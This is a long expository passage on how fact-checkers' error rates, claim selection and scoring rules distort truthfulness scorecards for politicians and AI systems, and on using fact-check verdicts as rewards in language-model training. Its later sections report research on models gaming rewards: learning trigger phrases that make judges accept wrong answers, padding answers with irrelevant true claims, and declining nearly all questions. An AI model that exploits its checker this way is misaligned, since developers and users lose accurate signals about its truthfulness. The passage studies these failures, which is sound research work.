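Even with equal error rates, chance can reverse the order in a small sample. A common standard is that the gap between two scores should be at least 1.96 standard errors. For the expected gap to reach that, each speaker needs about

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent claims. For Alice and Bob, with equal error rates, this comes to 254 claims each. With a perfect checker, it would be 96. Most of the extra cost comes from the smaller gap, since dividing by J² doubles the number of claims. The rest comes from the scores being closer to 50% than the truth shares are, which makes them vary more by chance.

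With 254 claims each, the observed gap would still fall short of the standard in about half of such comparisons. For the gap to reach the standard four times out of five, each speaker would need about 520 claims, or about 200 with a perfect checker. If 85% of Bob's claims were true instead of 80%, the figure of 254 would rise to about 950.

Few debates contain that many claims. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, LiveFC found 352 claims by Donald Trump and 339 by Joe Biden. Both counts are above 254 but well below 520, and LiveFC counts claims generously. Claims from the same debate are also not independent. If that made the margins of error a quarter wider, the minimum would rise from 254 to about 400, more than either candidate made. PolitiFact checked 30 claims from that debate. With 15 claims per speaker, the speakers' scores would have to differ by about 26 points to meet the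 standard, even with a perfect checker.

A single debate can usually reveal only large differences in truthfulness. A campaign provides more claims, but speakers may change subjects over the months, and the checker's error rates may change as a result.

### Metrics that misjudge whole systems

An AI system can produce thousands of claims overnight, so comparisons between systems rarely suffer from a shortage of claims, but they still suffer from checkers' uneven error rates. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers that decide whether a document supports a claim. On 11 human-labeled datasets, most containing text from several AI systems, they compared each system's true share of unsupported claims with the share that each checker rejected.

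The table gives three pairs of systems from their results. GPT-4-turbo is a general-purpose model, and Bespoke-7B is a small model trained for this task.

| Task and system | Unsupported, according to people | Rejected by GPT-4-turbo | Rejected by Bespoke-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of dialogue, "Model-Extra" | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% |
| Summaries of dialogue, "model E" | 19.3% | 12.6% | 16.9% |
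| Expert questions, Bing Chat | 16.7% | 34.1% | 44.0% |
| Expert questions, a system built on GPT-4 | 20.3% | 9.8% | 18.7% |
| Web questions, GPT-4 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Web questions, Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% |

The two systems that summarised dialogue were equally reliable, but GPT-4-turbo's verdicts make one look twice as reliable as the other. On the expert questions, Bing Chat was slightly ahead according to the human labels, by a margin small enough to be chance, but far behind according to both checkers. On the web questions, the order is right, but Bespoke-7B's verdicts show a gap of 22 points when the actual gap was 3.

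Overall, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-7B about a fifth. Godbole and Jia count a pair as misjudged if the human labels show a statistically significant difference and the verdicts do not, or the other way round. Some of these mistakes would occur even with equal error rates, because a smaller gap is harder to detect. But in 14 of GPT-4-turbo's 24 mistakes, by the counts in their appendix, its verdicts showed a significant difference that the human labels did not. Godbole and Jia write that no significant difference was completely reversed, although their appendix lists one reversal, by the checker MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

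Choosing a checker by its balanced accuracy, or equivalently by J, does not prevent these mistakes. On the dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo accepted 59% of unsupported claims and rejected 4% of supported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa accepted 37% and rejected 25%, so J is about 0.37 for both. But people found that an average of 19.5% of the systems' claims were unsupported, while GPT-4-turbo rejected 11% of claims and MiniCheck-RoBERTa rejected 32%. GPT-4-turbo therefore understated how much room the systems had to improve, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overstated it.

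Systems' scores differ partly because of how the systems write. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's pairs of adjacent words also appear in the source document. All five checkers tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source, so a system that paraphrases heavily loses points. They also tended to accept unsupported claims that shared many. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely followed the source's wording, so a system can raise its score by copying whole phrases and changing one detail.

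Some checkers also penalise claims that combine information from distant parts of a long document. A checker that can read only about 500 words at a time checks the claim against each piece of the document separately and keeps the most favourable result. If half the evidence is on page 1 and the other half is on page 9, no single piece supports the claim. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by making Bespoke-7B read documents in pieces even though it did not need to. On Wikipedia claims with long sources, it then accepted 63% of the supported claims, down from 84%.

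Godbole and Jia also tried using human labels for one system to correct the scores of the others. On descriptions of businesses from Yelp, Bespoke-7B's uncorrected scores were off by an average of 15 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula increased the average error to 27 points. Changing the threshold for accepting claims worked better. Bespoke-7B outputs a probability that the document supports the claim and normally accepts anything above 50%. Godbole and Jia moved this threshold until the share of rejected claims matched the human labels for one system, which cut the average error for the others to 6 points. But the score for the worst-affected system was still off by 13 points, enough to spoil many comparisons.

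They therefore advise checking a sample of verdicts on both systems before saying that one makes fewer unsupported claims than the other. The checkers they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may well have smaller errors. The advice would still apply to those, because a small difference in r can reverse a close comparison.

### Different scores from the same verdicts

Even when everyone accepts the verdicts, there are several ways to turn them into a score. Suppose a checker judges a debate between a mayor and a challenger. Of the mayor's 60 claims, it labels 42 "supported" and 8 "refuted", and abstains on 10. Of the challenger's 40, it labels 30 "supported" and 7 "refuted", and abstains on 3.

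| Score | Mayor | Challenger | Who looks better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported claims as a share of all claims | 70% | 75% | Challenger |
| Supported claims as a share of those with a verdict | 84% | 81% | Mayor |
| Number of refuted claims | 8 | 7 | Challenger |
| Refuted claims as a share of all claims | 13% | 18% | Mayor |

The top two rows differ only in how they treat abstentions. Counting abstentions as failures penalises claims that are hard to look up, while leaving them out rewards a speaker who makes false claims that nobody can check. Both choices bias the score, so a scorecard should at least give the number of abstentions beside it. The third row penalises speakers who make more claims, since they have more chances to be wrong.

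Trivial claims can also reverse the order. If ten of the mayor's supported claims are like "This city has a river", removing them lowers the share in the second row from 84% to 80%, just below the challenger's. An extractor that splits sentences finely creates many such claims, as SAFE did with the museum at Longwood House.

If five of the mayor's eight refuted claims are the same sentence about crime, counting that sentence once leaves the mayor with four refuted claims and the challenger with seven. Counting every repetition is reasonable for measuring how much false information the audience heard, but not for measuring how many of the mayor's beliefs are wrong. Repetitions also add little statistical information, because the checker will probably give the same verdict each time.

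Weighting claims by importance is meant to reduce the influence of trivial ones. Suppose each debater has eight central claims that count three times as much as the others, and the mayor gets five of them right and the challenger seven. Among claims with a verdict, the mayor's weighted score is then 79% and the challenger's 83%, which reverses their order again. Weights also make the score less precise. The effective number of claims is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so the mayor's 50 verdicts give about as much precision as 38 equally weighted ones. Somebody also has to decide which claims are central, preferably before seeing the verdicts.

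Scoring also requires deciding whether a statement with several factual assertions counts as one claim or several. PolitiFact sometimes rates such a statement as a whole, after looking at the individual pieces. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to treating several facts as one. The challenger's statement about burglaries in the earlier example, which had two true premises and a false conclusion, could count as one rejected statement or as three claims, two of them true. Splitting statements gives a more detailed score, but a speaker could then offset each false conclusion by adding true premises.

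On a graded scale, the cut-off between true and false can matter more than anything else. Smart Politics (2011), a blog at the University of Minnesota, counted PolitiFact's ratings of current and former officeholders from January 2010 to January 2011. There were 191 statements by Republicans and 179 by Democrats. The blog's counts give these shares of true statements:

| Ratings that count as true | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
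| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "True" only | 15% | 16% | Less than 1 point |
| "True" and "mostly true" | 31% | 42% | 11 points |
| "True", "mostly true" and "half true" | 47% | 75% | 28 points |

The same ratings can show a tie or a very large difference, depending on which ones count as false. Among commentators and pressure groups, that choice even changes whether conservatives or liberals did worse. If "barely true", which PolitiFact now calls "mostly false", counts as false, then 50% of conservatives' statements were false, against 41% of liberals'. If only "false" and "pants on fire" count, the figures were 29% for conservatives and 31% for liberals. These percentages come from about 85 statements, so the differences may be due to chance.

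Averaging all the ratings avoids a cut-off but requires a numerical value for each rating. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *True or false* condenses PolitiFact's ratings into one number per presidential administration: 0.57 for Obama (1,046 checks), 0.43 for Bush (227) and 0.21 for Trump (470). PolitiFact launched in August 2007, when the Bush administration had 17 months left, so it could have checked that administration's earlier statements only in retrospect.

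### Who selects the claims

Eric Ostermeier's post on Smart Politics mainly asked how PolitiFact had picked the statements it checked. PolitiFact had rated 39% of the Republicans' statements "false" or "pants on fire", compared with 12% of the Democrats', although it had checked about the same number from each party. Ostermeier accepted the individual ratings for the sake of argument. He quoted PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair, who had explained in 2009 that the staff check things they are curious about and statements they think are wrong. In the same interview, Adair compared a politician's tally to a baseball player's batting average.

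If editors prefer to check doubtful statements, a politician's tally describes only those statements. Comparing the tally to a batting average is misleading, because nobody chooses a player's at-bats according to whether he seems likely to miss.

A little arithmetic shows when such a tally can still be used to compare people. Let k be how many times as likely the editors are to check a false claim as a true one. Then

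odds that a checked claim is false = k × odds that any claim is false

With k = 9 for both debaters, the odds of a false claim rise from 1:9 to 1:1 for Alice and from 1:4 to 9:4 for Bob, so their scorecards show 50% and 69% false claims. Both figures are far too high, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 19, but the order is right. If the editors are more suspicious of Alice, with k = 9 for her and k = 2 for Bob, Bob's scorecard shows only 33% false claims and the order reverses. Selection therefore affects the ranking in the same way as the checker's error rates. The order stays right if k is the same for everyone, but if k differs between speakers, checking more claims does not remove the distortion.

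The same formula shows how uneven selection would have to be to explain a gap alone. In the Smart Politics data, the odds of a "false" or worse rating were 74:117 for Republicans and 22:157 for Democrats, a ratio of 4.5. If the two parties were equally truthful and the ratings were fair, the editors must have favoured false statements 4.5 times as strongly when choosing Republican statements as when choosing Democratic ones. During the 2016 campaign, PolitiFact rated 95 of Donald Trump's 158 checked claims and 16 of Hillary Clinton's 120 as "false" or worse. That gap is 47 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so chance can't explain it. For selection alone to explain it, the preference for false statements would have to be about ten times as strong for Trump as for Clinton. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured k, so a gap of a few points between two politicians'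 scorecards means very little.

Ostermeier acknowledged that one party might have made more false claims, and several readers commented that he had not ruled this out. One argued that showing bias would require finding widely heard Democratic falsehoods that PolitiFact had ignored, or showing that it applied different standards to the two parties. That is a fair demand of anyone who alleges bias, but a scorecard can mislead even without bias. PolitiFact looks for newsworthy statements, and one party's false statements may attract more news coverage.

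The Federalist (2016), a conservative magazine, accuses PolitiFact of repeatedly checking Republicans on the same facts, which adds to their "false" tally. The article is a partisan opinion piece that relies on chosen examples, but repeated checks of the same false claim do inflate a tally. Counting each distinct claim once would avoid this problem.

PolitiFact has both promoted comparisons and warned against them. Adair (2012), in *New feature compares PolitiFact report cards*, announced pages comparing the tallies of presidential candidates and of the two parties. A few months later, a New Jersey politician claimed that PolitiFact had listed Scott Walker as the governor who told the most lies. Adair (2012), in *No, that's not what the Truth-O-Meter said*, replied that PolitiFact had no complete accounting for all governors. The objection is sound, and it applies to the presidential candidates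 too, since PolitiFact had not checked everything they said either. PolitiFact still kept publishing comparisons. Sharockman (2016), in *The post-truth election?*, compared the nominees in three elections using more than 950 fact-checks. Jacobson (2020), in *How has Donald Trump fared on the Truth-O-Meter?*, found that 72% of 853 checked statements by Trump were in the bottom half of the scale, and explained that PolitiFact picks "newsworthy, questionable and interesting claims".

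Research on selection has not settled the dispute. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) reports that, among the statements American fact-checkers pick, false ones are more likely than true ones to mention Democratic politicians, with no significant difference for Republicans. These statements are about politicians, and presumably often by their opponents, so the result does not show whose own statements get more scrutiny. Uscinski and Butler argued more broadly that fact-checkers' methods, including how they select statements, are not scientific. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples from outlets that fact-check only irregularly, and so had repeated the selection problem they criticised.

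Two fact-checkers could agree on every claim they both check and still publish very different scorecards for the same person, because each also checks claims the other doesn't. In a set of 22,349 articles, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two almost always agreed on these claims, but only about 7% of the articles had a counterpart at the other organisation, partly because Snopes covers many rumours that have nothing to do with politicians.

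An automated checker can judge every claim in a speech, so editors no longer choose which ones to check. The extractor selects the claims instead, and if it misses more of one speaker's false claims than of another's, the formula with k applies in the same way.

### Rewarding acceptance and punishing rejection

So far, the speakers have not reacted to the score. If they know the rule, it affects what they decide to say. A simple rule gives 1 point for each accepted claim, takes away c points for each rejected one and gives 0 for silence. Suppose a speaker thinks a claim is true with probability q. The checker accepts it with probability a + Jq, so the expected number of points is

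(a + Jq) − c(1 − a − Jq) = (1 + c)(a + Jq) − c

This is above zero, and the speaker gains by making the claim, only if

q > (c/(1 + c) − a)/J

With a perfect checker, the threshold is c/(1 + c). The table compares this threshold with those for the example checker and for a checker that rejects 20% of true claims, as in Alice's unlucky case.

| Penalty c | Perfect checker | a = 20%, r = 10% | a = 20%, r = 20% |
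| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 92% |
| 9 | 90% | No claim pays | No claim pays |

At c = 1, the example checker makes speakers less careful than a perfect one would, because a claim that is more likely false than true can still raise their average score if the checker might accept it. At c = 3, it makes them more careful, because it might reject a true claim. At c = 9, a speaker who is certain of a claim gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 9 points the tenth time, for an average of zero. At that value of c or higher, staying silent scores at least as well on average as stating any truth.

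The penalty c also has a lower limit of a/(1 − a), which is 0.25 here. Below it, even a deliberate falsehood earns a positive score on average, so the penalty can influence honesty only between 0.25 and 9. Within that range, solving the formula for c shows that a penalty of about 4.9 would discourage claims that are less than 90% likely to be true. Uneven error rates affect what people say as well as how they score. For the checker with r = 20%, the upper limit is (1 − r)/r = 4, so a penalty of 4.9 would leave Alice better off making no claims, even true ones.

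How abstentions are scored also matters. If the example checker declines a random fifth of the claims and each abstention counts as a rejection, r rises to 28% and the upper limit falls to about 2.6. A penalty of 3 would then deter even claims that are certain to be true. If abstentions score 0, the threshold doesn't change, because declining at random reduces gains and losses by the same proportion.

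Speakers can exploit the rule by making trivial claims. At c = 1, each certain truth earns 0.8 points on average, so ten remarks about the river are worth 8 points. Scoring speakers by the share of their claims that are accepted only partly solves this problem. It also means that, with equal error rates, an extra claim raises a speaker's expected share only if it is more likely to be true than the speaker's average claim. A claim with an 85% chance of being true would lower Alice's score and raise Bob's, although it is equally informative from either of them. Either speaker would do best by making only one, very safe claim.

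These calculations assume that speakers know how likely their claims are to be true, care only about points and can't influence the checker through their wording. Real politicians meet none of these conditions fully, but there is evidence that they respond to being checked in a similar way. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) ran a field experiment with Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made any incorrect statements the week before, and then one of those statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it and tagged the politician on Twitter.

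The fact-checked politicians made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. They said less or made more unverifiable statements, both of which would score 0 under the rule above, rather than making more correct statements. Only ten politicians were fact-checked, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although Mattozzi and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot study and in observational data.

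They suggest that each further negative fact-check harms a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. In the points rule, this would mean that c rises with every rejection, so a politician whose claim has just been rejected should be more certain of the next one before making it. That politician's share of true claims would then rise on a scorecard that leaves out unverifiable statements, even with no additional true statements.

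## Using verdicts as rewards in training

When an automated fact-checker's verdicts are used as rewards, they determine how training changes the language model. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, for example eight, and the checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

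If the checker accepts three of eight answers, each accepted answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29 and each rejected one gets −0.77. If it accepts all eight or none, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### How J sets the direction of learning

The average reward is 1 − r for a right answer and a for a wrong one, so the gap between them is 1 − a − r, which is Youden's index J. With the example checker (a = 20%, r = 10%), right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. Subtracting the group average removes the reward they share and leaves the gap of 0.7 as the learning signal. If J is negative, wrong answers get the higher average reward, so training makes them more common.

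*Rate or Fate?* analyzes a whole training run that uses this signal. It predicts that whenever J is above 0, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero, as it would with a perfect checker. Random errors would then change how fast the model learns but not the final result.

Because the program divides by the standard deviation, the signal is J/σ, where σ = √[p(1 − p)] and p is the share of answers that the checker accepts, so the signal is not strictly proportional to J. When half of the model's answers are right, the example checker gives a signal 70% as strong as a perfect checker's. When 90% are right, the figure falls to 56%, so the checker's errors weaken the signal more towards the end of training. The paper's rule of thumb that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps therefore fits the middle of a run better than the end. Late in a run, cutting the share of wrong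 answers to a tenth multiplies the total number of steps by about three if the checker never rejects a right answer, but by about ten if it sometimes does.

The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- The checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so the model can't earn more by changing its style.
- The model already gives a right answer occasionally, because training can only strengthen what it produces.
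- Each training step is small, and training can go on indefinitely.
- Nothing holds the model near its starting point.

Many real training runs violate the last assumption by design. They subtract a penalty, based on KL divergence, that grows as the model's answers become less like the original model's. With this penalty, the point where the model settles depends on J, so a noisier checker leads to a worse final model however long training lasts.

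*Rate or Fate?* tests the prediction on Python programming by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 problems and randomly flipping the results of the tests that marked its programs. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first try, averaged over five runs.

| a | r | J | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
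| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. Training with the example checker's error rates (J = 0.7) added 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for a perfect checker. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly due to the training software, which gave no reward to answers that ran over the length limit.

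The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. At first, this model was right only 13% of the time. A checker with a = 0% and r = 70% would accept only about 4% of its answers, which makes σ small and J/σ about 1.6. A checker with a = 70% and r = 0% would accept 74%, and J/σ would be about 0.7. In groups of eight answers, the difference is smaller because the first checker often accepts none of them. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the second checker would have the higher J/σ. Gupta and Joshi cite this experiment as evidence that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same J, but that may hold only for models that are usually wrong.

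### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Without noise, the model's score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in training. When they randomly flipped passes and failures at the same rate, the loss in score stayed under one point at every rate they tried up to 20% (J = 0.6) and reached two points at 30% (J = 0.4). At 40%, the score dropped substantially. These results are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

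This noise was also less harmful than other kinds because it inverted the results for a whole group of answers at once. Those groups trained the model in exactly the wrong direction, but they were a minority, so the correctly scored groups outweighed them. Noise that affected single answers or single tests scrambled the comparisons within a group and did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the model's best score by about four points, compared with about one point for noise that affected whole groups.

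Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a question came up. A fact-checker with an outdated source would make the same mistake every time, and their experiments do not cover that case.

They also tried a grid of unequal error rates, but it can't show whether false acceptances or false rejections are worse. For each group of answers, the program decided at random whether to reject all the right ones and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. With a false acceptance rate (a) of 20% and a false rejection rate (r) of 10%, neither error occurs in 72% of groups, so right answers get the higher reward. Both errors occur in 2%, so wrong answers get the higher reward. In the other 26%, all answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing. The average signal is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, which is J again. Swapping the values of a and r gives the same three percentages, so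 the model would learn equally well either way.

Some models tolerate less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment, random rewards alone raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their opening words. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the apparent robustness may come from those models rather than the method.

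### Re-examining rejections and correcting the update

Someone who knows a and r can correct the reward. For the example checker, subtracting a from the reward and dividing by J gives 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection. Right answers then earn exactly 1 on average and wrong ones 0. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single verdict, so a small J magnifies the noise here too. The program has to make the correction after comparing the answers in a group, because the comparison subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which would undo an earlier correction.

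Two research groups tried such corrections in 2025. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues developed a version that needs only r, which it estimates during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second model. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimated the error rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

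Xu and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected were correct. Their system, TinyV, uses a small language model to recheck each rejected answer, and it can overturn the rejection. Training with TinyV improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but each training step took 6% longer.

Rechecking rejected claims seems well suited to fact-checking, because wrong rejections were VeriScore's main weakness in the human audit. But the second check can also accept false claims that the first correctly rejected. VeriScore's estimated error rates on biographies are a = 3% and r = 32%. If a second checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, independently of the first, the two together have a = 13% and r = 3%. J rises from 0.65 to 0.84, but about four times as many false claims are accepted. Gupta and Joshi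 note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

None of these corrections has been shown to work against errors that the model learns to exploit. Cai and colleagues' method also failed in a later test where the reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Whether the model can cause the checker's error explains many of the conflicting results in this field. Gupta and Joshi find that the studies largely agree on this point. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors tied to particular questions, such as a wrong reference answer, gradually lower accuracy or do limited damage. False acceptances that the model can trigger make progress stall or collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

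The arithmetic experiment with the word "python" was one of several in which researchers planted triggers that made a checker accept wrong answers. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training. When the trigger was opening an answer with "Certainly", the success rate stalled at 64.3%, compared to 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage. In another study, the language model used as a judge tended to accept openings that sounded like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

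Plesner and colleagues may have seen something similar when they replaced the programming tests with language models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, their model peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with noise-free training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. This pattern is consistent with the model exploiting the judge, but there was only one run per judge and nobody identified a trigger.

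Fact-checkers are more exposed to this than the checkers in most mathematics experiments. A rule that compares an answer with a reference rarely accepts a wrong one, and a model can usually avoid having a correct answer rejected by writing it in the expected format. Most fact-checkers are language models, which tend to accept too much when they judge answers in training. Their mistakes also follow patterns. For example, Godbole and Jia found that checkers often accept unsupported claims that copy the source's wording.

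Suppose a checker accepts 60% of false claims that contain "according to official figures" and 10% of other false claims. If a model uses the phrase in one false claim in fifty, a is 11%. If training leads the model to use it in every false claim, a rises to 60%, and with r = 10%, J falls from 0.79 to 0.30. True claims still get a higher average reward than false ones, so training still favours the right answer on questions where the model can produce it. Where it can't, training favours a wrong answer that contains the phrase, so the damage would be greatest on the subjects where readers most need a warning.

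There is some evidence of such drift outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model on medical questions, with either a weak or a strong judge awarding points for the criteria each answer met. The weak judge's error rates were fairly low at the start, with a = 10% and r = 7% when measured against a panel of stronger models. But among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with the strong judge.

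### A reward that favours padding

A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, but a biography contains dozens of claims, and the model chooses how many to make. The reward therefore needs a formula that combines the verdicts. FactGRPO, a method by Xilun Chen and colleagues, uses VeriScore to find T claims in an answer, of which S are supported, and computes

reward = S/(1 + T) + w₁ × log(1 + S) + w₂ × relevance

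The first term is close to the share of supported claims, with a 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail. The third, relevance, is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not. In the released version, w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1.

Suppose a model has to write a biography and the checker makes no mistakes. The table compares four possible answers, assuming that only the focused one earns the relevance bonus.

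| Answer | T | S | S/(1 + T) | Relevance bonus | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focused biography | 10 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Same biography plus ten true remarks about the person's profession | 20 | 18 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Thirteen true remarks about the profession, none about the person | 13 | 13 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| "I don't know this person" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The padded biography scores higher than the focused one, and an answer that ignores the person scores higher than both. With w₁ = 0.1, the detail term would widen the padded biography's lead from 0.03 to 0.10. Adding a supported claim on any subject always raises S/(1 + T). Adding a doubtful claim also raises it on average if the checker's probability of accepting the claim is higher than the current value of S/(1 + T). A relevance bonus above 0.20 would put the focused biography first in this example,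 but training would then depend more on another judge that can be wrong.

Amatya and colleagues found such answers when they trained a model with only the first term. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about the New Zealander Rangi Te Kanawa, the model gave facts about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa, and this answer scored 0.67.

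### Five training methods tested again

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other methods that use factuality signals in training. They first copied each method's original set-up as closely as possible, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

FLAME trains a model to prefer whichever of its answers has the larger share of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues reproduced its improvement in biographies, but at about half the published size. The claim that this training does not make answers less helpful did not hold up, since a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model only 38% of the time, compared with a published 51%. FactAlign marks whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. The model its developers released made fewer unsupported claims per answer than the model it started from (12.0, down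 from 14.7) and more supported ones (32.4, up from 30.5). A smaller model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without part of the original data, got worse.

KnowRL gives 2 points for a right short answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to the points rule from the previous section with a penalty of c = 2, so declining is better unless an answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model declining 97–100% of the time, though a run with the published settings and preparatory training did not. The released model's accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its developers had reported, but that figure counts only the questions it answered. Of 500 questions, the model declined 93%, up from 10%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine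 to two.

To compare the five methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then used each one to train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows VeriScore's results for 490 biographies and the share of 817 TruthfulQA questions that each version answered correctly.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography | Average share supported | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
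| No extra training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

None of the improvements in this table is statistically significant. FactGRPO did gain a significant 1.7 points on a measure that counts only relevant claims and combines their number with the share that are supported. But the gain was no longer significant after a small change in how many supported claims counted as enough.

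FAITH trains a model to answer or decline according to an estimate of its knowledge. It has the highest share of supported claims because its biographies are so short that they contain hardly any claims. The average biography fell from 274 words to about three during the first stage of training, in which the model imitates short quiz answers, so the reward did not cause the drop. Across the five methods, the imitation stage accounted for most of the changes, and the later training on rewards or preferences added little.

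The evidence that FactGRPO's reward caused padding is also weaker than it looks. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies and described this as the model exploiting the reward. But the range for methods that write long answers is 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO is at the bottom. Its average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72 during training, which suggests that the model learned little about how to raise it. A language model also decided which claims were irrelevant, and people agreed with only 55% of its decisions in the audited sample. The formula clearly favours padding, but this experiment does not show that training increased it.

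Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. A longer run might have had a larger effect, for better or worse. They also trained small add-on components, called adapters, instead of the whole model, and ran each method only once. The methods did not work reliably with modest compute on one 8-billion-parameter model, but this doesn't show that the published gains were wrong.

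With FactGRPO, the reported share of supported claims rose from 26% to 47% in biographies and from 60% to 80% in answers to general requests for facts. The number of supported claims per answer also rose on the general requests, from 31 to 37, so the model was not simply saying less. However, VeriScore provided both the rewards and the final scores, and it counts irrelevant claims as successes in both. FAITH's reported gain averaged about ten points, but only 1.2 without a final step that corrects answers using retrieved documents, so most of that gain did not come from training.

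### Penalising only contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against passages from the web. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because the method does not split the answer into claims, it avoids extraction errors and runs two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

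They trained Qwen3 8B with this reward and, separately, with their own version of a VeriScore reward. The first three rows show the percentage of claims or answers that were wrong. The last row shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those in a standard set, after adjusting for length.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Contradiction reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
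| Wrong claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Wrong claims in answers on other subjects | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers to short questions (PopQA) | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Answer preferred by a judge | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

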